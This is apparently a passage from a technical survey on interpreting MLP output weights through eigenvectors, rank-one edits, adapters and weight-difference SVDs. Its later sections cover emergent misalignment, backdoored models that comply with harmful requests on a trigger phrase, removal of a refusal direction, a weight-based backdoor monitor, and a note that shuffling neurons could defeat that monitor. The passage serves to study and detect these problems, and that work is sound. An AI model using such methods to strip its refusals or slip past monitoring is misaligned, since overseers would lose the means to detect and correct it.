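All the methods above that work on $W_{\text{out}}$ alone leave open how the layer computes its hidden activations. For one architecture, an analyst can decompose the input and output weights together without approximation. A bilinear layer is a SwiGLU layer without the Swish function, so each hidden activation is a product of two linear projections, $h_i = (g_i \cdot x)(p_i \cdot x)$. The amount that the layer writes along any chosen direction $u$ is then a quadratic function of the input:

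$$u \cdot (W_{\text{out}}\,h) = x^{\top} Q\,x, \qquad Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (u \cdot w_i)\,\big(g_i p_i^{\top} + p_i g_i^{\top}\big).$$

Because $Q$ is symmetric, it has orthogonal eigenvectors $e_j$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, and

$$x^{\top} Q\,x = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(e_j \cdot x)^2.$$

Each eigenvector is a direction in the residual stream that the layer reads to write along $u$. For example, if the layer writes $x_1 x_2$ along $u$, the eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalues $1/2$ and $-1/2$. The output along $u$ is large and positive when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are large and have the same sign, and negative when their signs differ. Sun and colleagues used the same algebra to explain massive activations in Llama 2, although it holds only approximately in that model and for particular tokens.

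*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) proposed bilinear layers because an analyst can only find out how a ReLU changes the result by running the network on an input. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) developed the eigenvector method and tested it mainly on small image classifiers. For handwritten digits, only a few eigenvalues per digit were large, and the leading eigenvectors resembled pen strokes or whole digits. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percent. The top eigenvectors of separately trained models had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

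They also trained a classifier on a hidden rule that labelled an image "true" if it resembled a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. The decomposition gave one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector alone was enough to perform the task.

In a language model, they found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not". They also found that many of the model's output features were well correlated with low-rank approximations of $Q$. For both results, they used sparse autoencoder features as $u$, so the method did not find the write directions itself.

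The analyst can choose directions $u$ that are not orthogonal, so the method fits superposition. When the features are not known, Pearce and colleagues suggest flattening all the interaction matrices into one large matrix and taking its SVD, which makes the write directions orthogonal again.

The main limit is that the exact formula for bilinear layers does not apply to the many newer models that use SwiGLU, although bilinear layers perform almost as well in language modelling.

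### Comparison with the SVD

| Method | Data needed | Unique answer? | Relation to the original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | None | Yes, up to sign, if singular values differ | Exact |
| Tiled SVD | None | Only for a fixed neuron order and block width | Exact if all terms are kept |
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | None, or a few thousand tokens | No guarantee | Approximate |
| Semi-nonnegative factorisation | Hidden activations on text | No guarantee | Keeps $W_{\text{out}}$, approximates $h$ |
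| VPD | Training text | No guarantee | Exact with the remainder $\Delta$ |
| ASPD | Two billion tokens in the tests above | No guarantee | Need not sum to the weights |
| Bilinear eigenvectors | None, once $u$ is known | Yes, up to sign, if eigenvalues differ | Exact for the whole layer |
| Transcoder | Training text | No guarantee | Replaces the layer |

The SVD also takes the least compute. Suslik and colleagues note that truncated SVD solves their low-rank problem in closed form, whereas adding a sparsity constraint makes the problem non-convex, so an optimiser can reach different solutions from different starting points. VPD and ASPD also require training a network that determines when each component is active.

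Another advantage of the SVD is that it always gives the same directions for the same weights wherever the singular values are well separated. For a trained decomposition, the analyst has to test this by retraining with a different random seed and finding the closest match in the second run for each write direction in the first. With 10,000 directions in a 768-dimensional stream, the best match by chance would have a cosine of about 0.15. A direction that reappears with a cosine near 1 is a stable result of the method, but it still needs a causal test.

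## Low-rank changes to the output matrix made by fine-tuning and editing

Pretraining gives $W_{\text{out}}$ so many functions that no decomposition cleanly separates them. A later change to the matrix is often a much simpler object. Suppose someone edits the toy matrix from the first section so that its first neuron writes $(10, 3)$ instead of $(10, 2)$:

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 5 \\ 2 & 11 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 5 \\ 3 & 11 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_1 - W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

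The write directions of $W_1$ are within one degree of those of $W_0$, so the edit is almost undetectable in an SVD of $W_1$. An SVD of the difference $W_1 - W_0$ has a single term, with write direction $(0,1)$ and trigger direction $(1,0)$.

Many changes are low-rank by design. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune a model with few trainable parameters, freezes a weight matrix and trains only an added product of two thin matrices. At rank one the product is $b a^{\top}$, and an adapter on $W_{\text{out}}$ adds $s\,(a \cdot h)\,b$ to the layer's output, where $s$ is a fixed scale. An analyst can read the write direction $b$ directly from the adapter.

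The change in $W_{\text{out}}$ may still be only part of the change in what the layer writes. If fine-tuning also alters earlier weights, so that the hidden activations on some text go from $h_0$ to $h_1$, then

$$W_1 h_1 - W_0 h_0 = (W_1 - W_0)\,h_1 + W_0\,(h_1 - h_0).$$

A decomposition of $W_1 - W_0$ covers only the part of the change in the MLP's output that comes from changed output weights. It leaves out the part that comes from changed neuron activations. DPO's effect on the toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium, for example, was almost entirely in the activations, because the neurons' columns hardly changed. If fine-tuning changes only one layer's $W_{\text{out}}$, the activation part is zero at that layer.

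### Rank-one edits of facts

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, the best-known rank-one edit. ROME changes one fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, by editing one layer's $W_{\text{out}}$. Like Geva and colleagues, the paper treats the MLP layer as a key-value memory. The key $k$ is the vector of hidden activations at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over several contexts. The value $v$ is an output vector, found by gradient descent, that makes the model give the new answer.

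The edited matrix must map $k$ to $v$ while disturbing other writes as little as possible. With $C$ again the second-moment matrix of the hidden activations, the problem is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta h\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Delta\, C\, \Delta^{\top}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad (W_{\text{out}} + \Delta)\,k = v .$$

Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $2\Delta C = \lambda k^{\top}$ for some vector $\lambda$, so every row of $\Delta$ is a multiple of $k^{\top}C^{-1}$. The constraint then fixes the multiples:

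$$\Delta = \frac{(v - W_{\text{out}}\,k)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}.$$

The write direction is the difference between the desired write and the current one. The trigger direction is $C^{-1}k$ rather than $k$, which reduces the edit's effect on common activation patterns. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations are uncorrelated and have mean squares of 1 and 0.01, and let $k = (1,1)$. The edit then multiplies its write direction by about $0.01\,h_1 + 0.99\,h_2$. An ordinary input that activates only the first neuron, $h = (1,0)$, receives about 1 percent of the change made at $k$. It would receive half of that change if the trigger direction were $k$.

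### Locating a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that where causal tracing locates a fact does little to predict which layer is best to edit. Meng and colleagues had chosen where to edit partly by causal tracing, which pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the model, and the success of their edits had seemed to confirm that those layers store the facts.

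The formula for $\Delta$ helps to explain why. It has a solution for any nonzero key and any value, in any layer, even one that played no part in recalling the fact. Suppose layer 5 writes 3 units in favour of "Paris", and an edit makes layer 15 write 6 units in favour of "Rome". The model now answers "Rome", although the edit did not change the weights that produced "Paris".

A successful edit therefore shows that a write at that point can control the answer, but not that the original answer came from there. Causal tracing measures whether restoring an activation restores the answer, which is a different question, so its disagreement with the editing results does not prove the tracing wrong. Evidence about the original mechanism has to come from interventions on the unedited weights, such as removing the existing term and checking whether the model loses the fact.

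### Removing a direction from the weights

Another kind of edit deletes a direction instead of adding one. For a unit vector $u$ in the residual stream,

$$W_{\text{out}} \leftarrow W_{\text{out}} - \alpha\,u\,(u^{\top}W_{\text{out}})$$

scales down every neuron's write along $u$, and with $\alpha = 1$ the layer can no longer write along $u$ at all. The change has rank one, and its trigger direction lists how much each neuron used to write along $u$. Arditi and colleagues (2024) removed a direction linked to refusals in this way. Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, projected a whole toxicity subspace out of MLP output weights, which replaces $uu^{\top}$ with a projector $P$.

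The edit also removes writes along $u$ that served other purposes, so it can harm the model's predictions on unrelated text. Ruscio and Thompson measured both this harm and the drop in the target words' probability. They built $u$ as a weighted average of the unembedding rows for the target words (capitals, continents and chemical elements), and applied the edit with $\alpha = 0.5$ to the attention output matrix and $W_{\text{out}}$ in every layer. In two base Llama models, the log-probability of the targets fell by 3.0 and 3.4 nats, making them roughly 20 to 30 times less likely. It fell by 1.9 to 2.8 nats in six of eight fine-tuned models. Perplexity on other text rose by 0 to 11 percent.

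They then repeated the edit on four versions of the much smaller Pythia-410M. This time they also split $u$ into a part inside the span of the unembedding's 50 strongest directions and a part outside it, rescaled each part to unit length, and added random edits of equal size.

| Direction edited | Change in target log-probability (nats) | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Full average | −3.78 to −4.06 | 1.31 to 1.65 |
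| Part inside the 50 strongest directions | −3.00 to −3.63 | 1.93 to 3.03 |
| Part outside them | −1.33 to −1.54 | 1.00 |
| Random, equal size | −0.02 to −0.03 | 1.00 to 1.01 |

The part of the edit outside the strongest unembedding directions still made the targets about four times less likely, with no measurable harm. Those directions affect many tokens at once, so an edit along them is hard to confine to a few words.

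The random controls rule out the size of the edit as the explanation, but the result provides little evidence about circuits. The direction comes from the target words' unembedding rows, so reducing writes along it should lower those words' logits regardless of what the layers were computing. The main empirical finding is that the rest of the network did not compensate. The exception was OLMo-2-7B after DPO, where the targets' log-probability fell by only 0.03 nats, and Ruscio and Thompson could not fully explain why.

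### Rank-one adapters and emergent misalignment

Training sets an adapter's write direction. Adapters became important in the study of emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that earlier research found the effect across model families and sizes, even with a single rank-one adapter, but that researchers still dispute why narrow data generalises so broadly.

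*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the rank-one setup and reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour during training. Its companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025), found that differently fine-tuned models represent the misalignment along similar directions.

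In a replication, *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) confirmed the behaviour but did not confirm the transition. They trained a rank-one adapter on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At regular checkpoints, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had GPT-4o-mini score them. Misaligned answers rose sharply in the first risky phase. About 40 safe examples then seemed to remove the misalignment, and further risky training failed to bring it back. This apparent recovery depended on the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. When the lengths were matched, risky training misaligned the model again.

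To look for the transition, Rao and colleagues followed the adapter's vectors through training. If $w_t$ is one of the vectors at step $t$, they computed

$$\cos\big(w_{t+5} - w_t,\; w_{t-5} - w_t\big),$$

which is −1 when the vector moves in a straight line and +1 when it reverses. The value spiked near step 200 in the first phase, but the spike did not coincide with the onset of misalignment, and later phases showed oscillations whether the model was getting better or worse. The comparison is looser than it should be, because the misalignment scores that the paper sets against this spike come from runs with rank-32 adapters. Rao and colleagues also do not specify which weight matrix carried the single adapter, so the result is about rank-one changes in general rather than $W_{\text{out}}$ in particular.

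When a behaviour appears after training a single rank-one adapter, its cause is unusually clear. The rest of the model is frozen, so if the adapter is on an output matrix, every difference between the original and fine-tuned models comes from adding one vector to the residual stream, scaled by one number per token. Adding this vector is therefore sufficient to produce the behaviour, and no patching is needed to show it. This does not explain why later layers turn the added vector into harmful answers on many topics, or show whether a model fine-tuned without the rank restriction would use the same direction.

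### An adapter on the down-projection that behaves like a constant

The most detailed evidence about adapters on $W_{\text{out}}$ comes from a study of another kind of surprising generalisation. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks where the model has to infer something that no single training example states. In one task, the model learns to always pick the risky option (or always the safe one) and later has to describe its own attitude to risk. In another, it trains on inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name and later has to say what the function does.

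In one study, researchers placed a rank-64 adapter on the down-projection of a single layer. On the risk task, an adapter at layer 22 worked as well as adapters on all MLP matrices in every layer. On the function task, the single-layer adapter worked far better than adapting all layers, which produced almost no generalisation.

The adapter's design allowed it to write in 64 directions, but training left it using almost only one. Wang and colleagues recorded the vector it added at each of 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value.

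The adapter also responded to unrelated text, which suggests that the trigger direction matters little. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the adapter with a constant vector. Vectors extracted from the adapter reproduced much of its behaviour on the function task, though less reliably. Constant vectors trained from scratch matched or outperformed the adapters on every task except one with a backdoor, where no method generalised well. On the function and location tasks, the trained vector was added only at the codename's tokens.

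For the risk task, the extracted vectors often had readable token lists. One trained for safety promoted "lowering", "cautious" and "reductions", along with "clarinet". The vectors for other tasks had no readable lists. Training on one function with different random seeds produced vectors that taught the model the same function but had low cosine similarity to each other. So even when one write direction is known exactly, other directions can work too. Soligo and colleagues, by contrast, reported convergence for misalignment.

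In the backdoor task, Wang and colleagues trained a vector that they always added at the last token, yet the model behaved riskily only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. When they restored the original attention queries at that token from the adapted layer onwards, the backdoor stopped working. The vector probably makes later heads attend to the trigger phrase when it is present. If so, the condition is implemented downstream of the adapter, in those heads' attention, and no analysis of the adapter's own trigger direction would find it.

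Other adapter experiments do not show a special role for $W_{\text{out}}$. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), removing the MLP adapters from a model trained for reasoning did much more damage than removing the attention adapters, but the adapters on the gate projection had the largest average effect. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compared adapters on one MLP matrix at a time and found the down-projection noticeably worse than the up-projection at combining safety with reasoning ability. The results are more favorable for plain fine-tuning loss, which Ruscio and Thompson lowered by 0.244 nats with adapters on the two output matrices and by 0.248 nats with the same number of trainable parameters spread across all six types of matrix they considered.

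### The SVD of a weight difference

When fine-tuning updates all the weights, the change need not be low-rank, but its largest singular terms may still identify what the model learned. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, give an idealised reason. If gradient descent repeatedly trains on one fixed input $h$, each step adds a multiple of $g_t h^{\top}$, where $g_t$ is the gradient at the layer's output. The total is

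$$W_1 - W_0 = -\eta\,\Big(\sum_t g_t\Big) h^{\top},$$

with learning rate $\eta$. It has rank one, and its trigger direction is the training input. Real fine-tuning mixes many inputs, so a behaviour has to recur often, or with large gradients, to stand out.

One method takes the SVD of the change that fine-tuning makes to each layer's attention output matrix and down-projection, and keeps the 20 leading write directions of each change. It then monitors the cosine between the residual stream and each direction, and flags a conversation if any token's cosine falls outside the range seen so far for that direction.

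Ordinary conversations should trigger few alarms. After $n$ exchangeable conversations, the newest has a $1/n$ chance of having the largest value along a given direction and the same chance of having the smallest, so with $t$ directions the false positive rate is at most $2t/n$. Zhong and Raghunathan leave out the last three layers, which gives a 32-layer model 1,160 directions and a bound of about 5 percent after 45,000 conversations. In the backdoor tests, the measured rates were below 1 percent.

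#### Detection of backdoors

Zhong and Raghunathan tested models trained to comply with harmful requests whenever a secret phrase appears. In eight of the nine setups, the monitor flagged between 93 and 100 percent of completions that contained the phrase. In the ninth, a LoRA model with several possible phrases, it flagged 67 percent, although the paper's text gives 93 percent as the minimum. They attribute the lower rate to phrases such as "2024" that also occur in ordinary conversations. Retraining with unusual phrases raised the rate only to 70 percent, so common phrases can't be the whole explanation.

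For five of the backdoored models, they also decomposed the fine-tuned matrices themselves. This is the most direct comparison available between interpreting a matrix and interpreting a change to it.

| Model | Prompts flagged, SVD of the difference | Prompts flagged, SVD of the fine-tuned matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 41.2% |
| 4 | 100% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

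The false positive rate was below 2 percent in the first column of results and about 10 percent in the second, so on models 1 and 4 the undifferenced method did worse than flagging prompts at random. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that noise left over from the weights' random initialisation hides the backdoor. The changes that pretraining made to the matrices could hide it too.

None of these figures is for $W_{\text{out}}$ alone, because the monitor combines MLP and attention matrices. The paper closely examines only one direction, which separated prompts with the secret phrase from those without it. This was the twelfth singular direction of the attention output matrix in layer 4, so an analyst who read only the first few would have missed it.

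#### Unlearning and ordinary fine-tuning

Detection was less consistent for models trained to forget a topic. The monitor flagged 91 percent of completions about Harry Potter in one model and 95 percent about harmful subjects in another, but only 36 percent in a model trained to forget hazardous biology and computer security. Removing flagged directions from the stream restored 77 percent of the last model's original performance on the biology questions. This is causal evidence that the directions matter, but the intervention removes the stream's component along $u$, including whatever the base model would have written there. Subtracting only the term $\sigma\,u v^{\top}$ that fine-tuning added would be a cleaner test.

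Zhong and Raghunathan also used the method to audit three ordinary instruction-tuned models. They passed a million conversations through each model and had a language model summarise the ten most extreme conversations at each end of every direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. On 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50 percent of its answers, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent. But the summaries are often vague. Between 47 and 67 percent of them, depending on the model, contained the word "multilingual".

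OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could check what the directions missed. Political content made up 2 to 4 percent of the fine-tuning data they sampled, but none of the directions' summaries mentioned politics. They argue that training on a topic need not change a model's behaviour. That is plausible, but if so, the lack of a direction for a topic is weak evidence that the topic was absent from the data.

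An attacker could defeat the method by reordering the model's hidden dimensions. For instance, shuffling an MLP's neurons makes $W_1 - W_0$ large and almost meaningless without changing the model's behaviour. The large difference would at least show that someone had tampered with the weights.

### Why fine-tuning changes reading and writing matrices differently

The gradient of any weight matrix is a sum of terms $g_t a_t^{\top}$, where $a_t$ is the matrix's input ($h_t$ for $W_{\text{out}}$). Ruscio and Thompson point out that the residual stream is on the input side of some matrices and the output side of others. Query and key matrices read from the stream, so the stream directions in their updates come from the activations $a_t$, while output matrices write to the stream, so theirs come from the gradients $g_t$. Activations vary mostly along a few directions whatever the training objective,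 so the matrices that read from the stream should change in a recognisable pattern.

To check this, they computed the relative subspace fraction of each weight change in 14 models fine-tuned from seven base models. This fraction averages 1 for a randomly oriented change. They computed it for two 50-dimensional subspaces, one spanned by the leading directions of the layer's input activations and the other by the leading directions of the unembedding.

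| Matrices | Activation subspace | Unembedding subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| Value, gate and up (12 models) | 1.36 | 1.06 |
| Attention output and $W_{\text{out}}$ | 1.28 | 1.10 |

Fine-tuning thus adds little to the output matrices in the directions that move the logits most. The ratios are somewhat higher for the preference-tuning stage alone, at 1.15 in Tulu 3 8B and 1.29 in OLMo-2-7B. Even in OLMo-2-7B, only 1.6 percent of the change's energy lies in the unembedding subspace.

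The gradients reaching the output matrices are concentrated in relatively few directions, though. In OLMo-2-1B, 50 of 2,048 directions held between 43 and 59 percent of the gradients' variance during supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Those directions were mostly outside the unembedding subspace, overlapping it by 0.026 to 0.035, barely above the chance value of 0.024.

Preference tuning itself does not cause the pattern. Ruscio and Thompson trained copies of Pythia-410M for 128 steps with ordinary text prediction, supervised fine-tuning or DPO, and the output matrices' ratio for the unembedding subspace was 1.42 each time. The stage of training seems to matter more than the objective. During Pythia's pretraining, the ratio for the full output matrices rose from 1.00 to a peak of 2.52 at step 1,000 and fell to 1.30 by the end, and the gradients' overlap with the subspace peaked at the same step.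 But an objective applied late in training can still break the pattern, as in a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned for text retrieval, which had a ratio of 1.71.

These results are a reason for caution in reading the leading directions of $W_1 - W_0$ as token lists. If most of the change lies outside the unembedding's strongest directions, its immediate effect on the logits may be small, and it may affect behaviour mainly through later layers. The unreadable vectors in Wang and colleagues' function task are consistent with this. But the 50 strongest directions are a small part of the residual stream, and Xu found that weaker ones can still determine which of the likely tokens the model predicts.

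An SVD of a weight difference depends partly on the optimiser used in training, as well as on what the model learned. In the Pythia runs, the raw gradients of the query and key matrices had activation-subspace ratios of 7.6 to 10.0, while the steps that the Adam optimiser took had ratios of 3.1 to 5.9. Adam rescales each weight separately, which spreads the update over more directions.

### Copying weights from one model to another

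A weight difference shows where training changed the parameters, but many of those changes may not affect the behaviour of interest. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do by copying selected weights from a fine-tuned model into its base model. The experiments covered six formatting instructions, such as answering entirely in capital letters, mainly in Llama-3.2-3B.

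The method needs a measure of whether the base model has registered the instruction. Sun and colleagues average the difference in the tuned model's residual stream with and without the instruction, at a layer where adding the resulting vector to the base model restores the behaviour. If $F$ is the cosine between a model's stream and this vector, the score of a component $c$ is the average over prompts of

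$$\frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ copied}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}.$$

A component is an attention head or a single neuron. Copying a neuron means copying its gate and up-projection weights and its column of $W_{\text{out}}$.

On the capital-letters task, activation patching mainly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching, which copies weights, mainly picked out neurons in early layers. Removing the top heads badly damaged performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little. Restoring the top early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues infer that early neurons create the signal and that the heads collect and route it. The neurons they reached by tracing backwards from the 20 highest-ranked heads overlapped with those found by weight patching by 25 to 51 percent on average, depending on the task.

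This separation is one reason activation-based localisation can mislead someone choosing weights to edit. A head can be essential for passing a signal on even if fine-tuning introduced the new behaviour elsewhere. The scores are also limited because they test one component at a time. Removing a modest group of early neurons could make the behaviour collapse abruptly even if no single neuron accounted for it.

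Scoring every neuron exactly took about 25 hours in the 3B model and would take longer in larger ones, so Sun and colleagues also used a gradient-based estimate that takes seconds. The estimate recovered 80 percent of the top 1,000 neurons in the 3B model, but only 53 percent in the 8B model and 49 percent in the 13B model.

They also ranked neurons using only one of the three matrices. The gate or up-projection weights alone recovered a substantial part of the full ranking, but the $W_{\text{out}}$ columns alone did markedly worse. The two-part formula at the start of this section suggests why. Copying only the output weights adds $(W_1 - W_0)\,h_0$, where $h_0$ is the base model's activations, so a new column adds nothing to the output if its neuron does not fire. For these instructions, much of the change from fine-tuning was in when neurons fire, which an SVD of the difference in $W_{\text{out}}$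 would not show.
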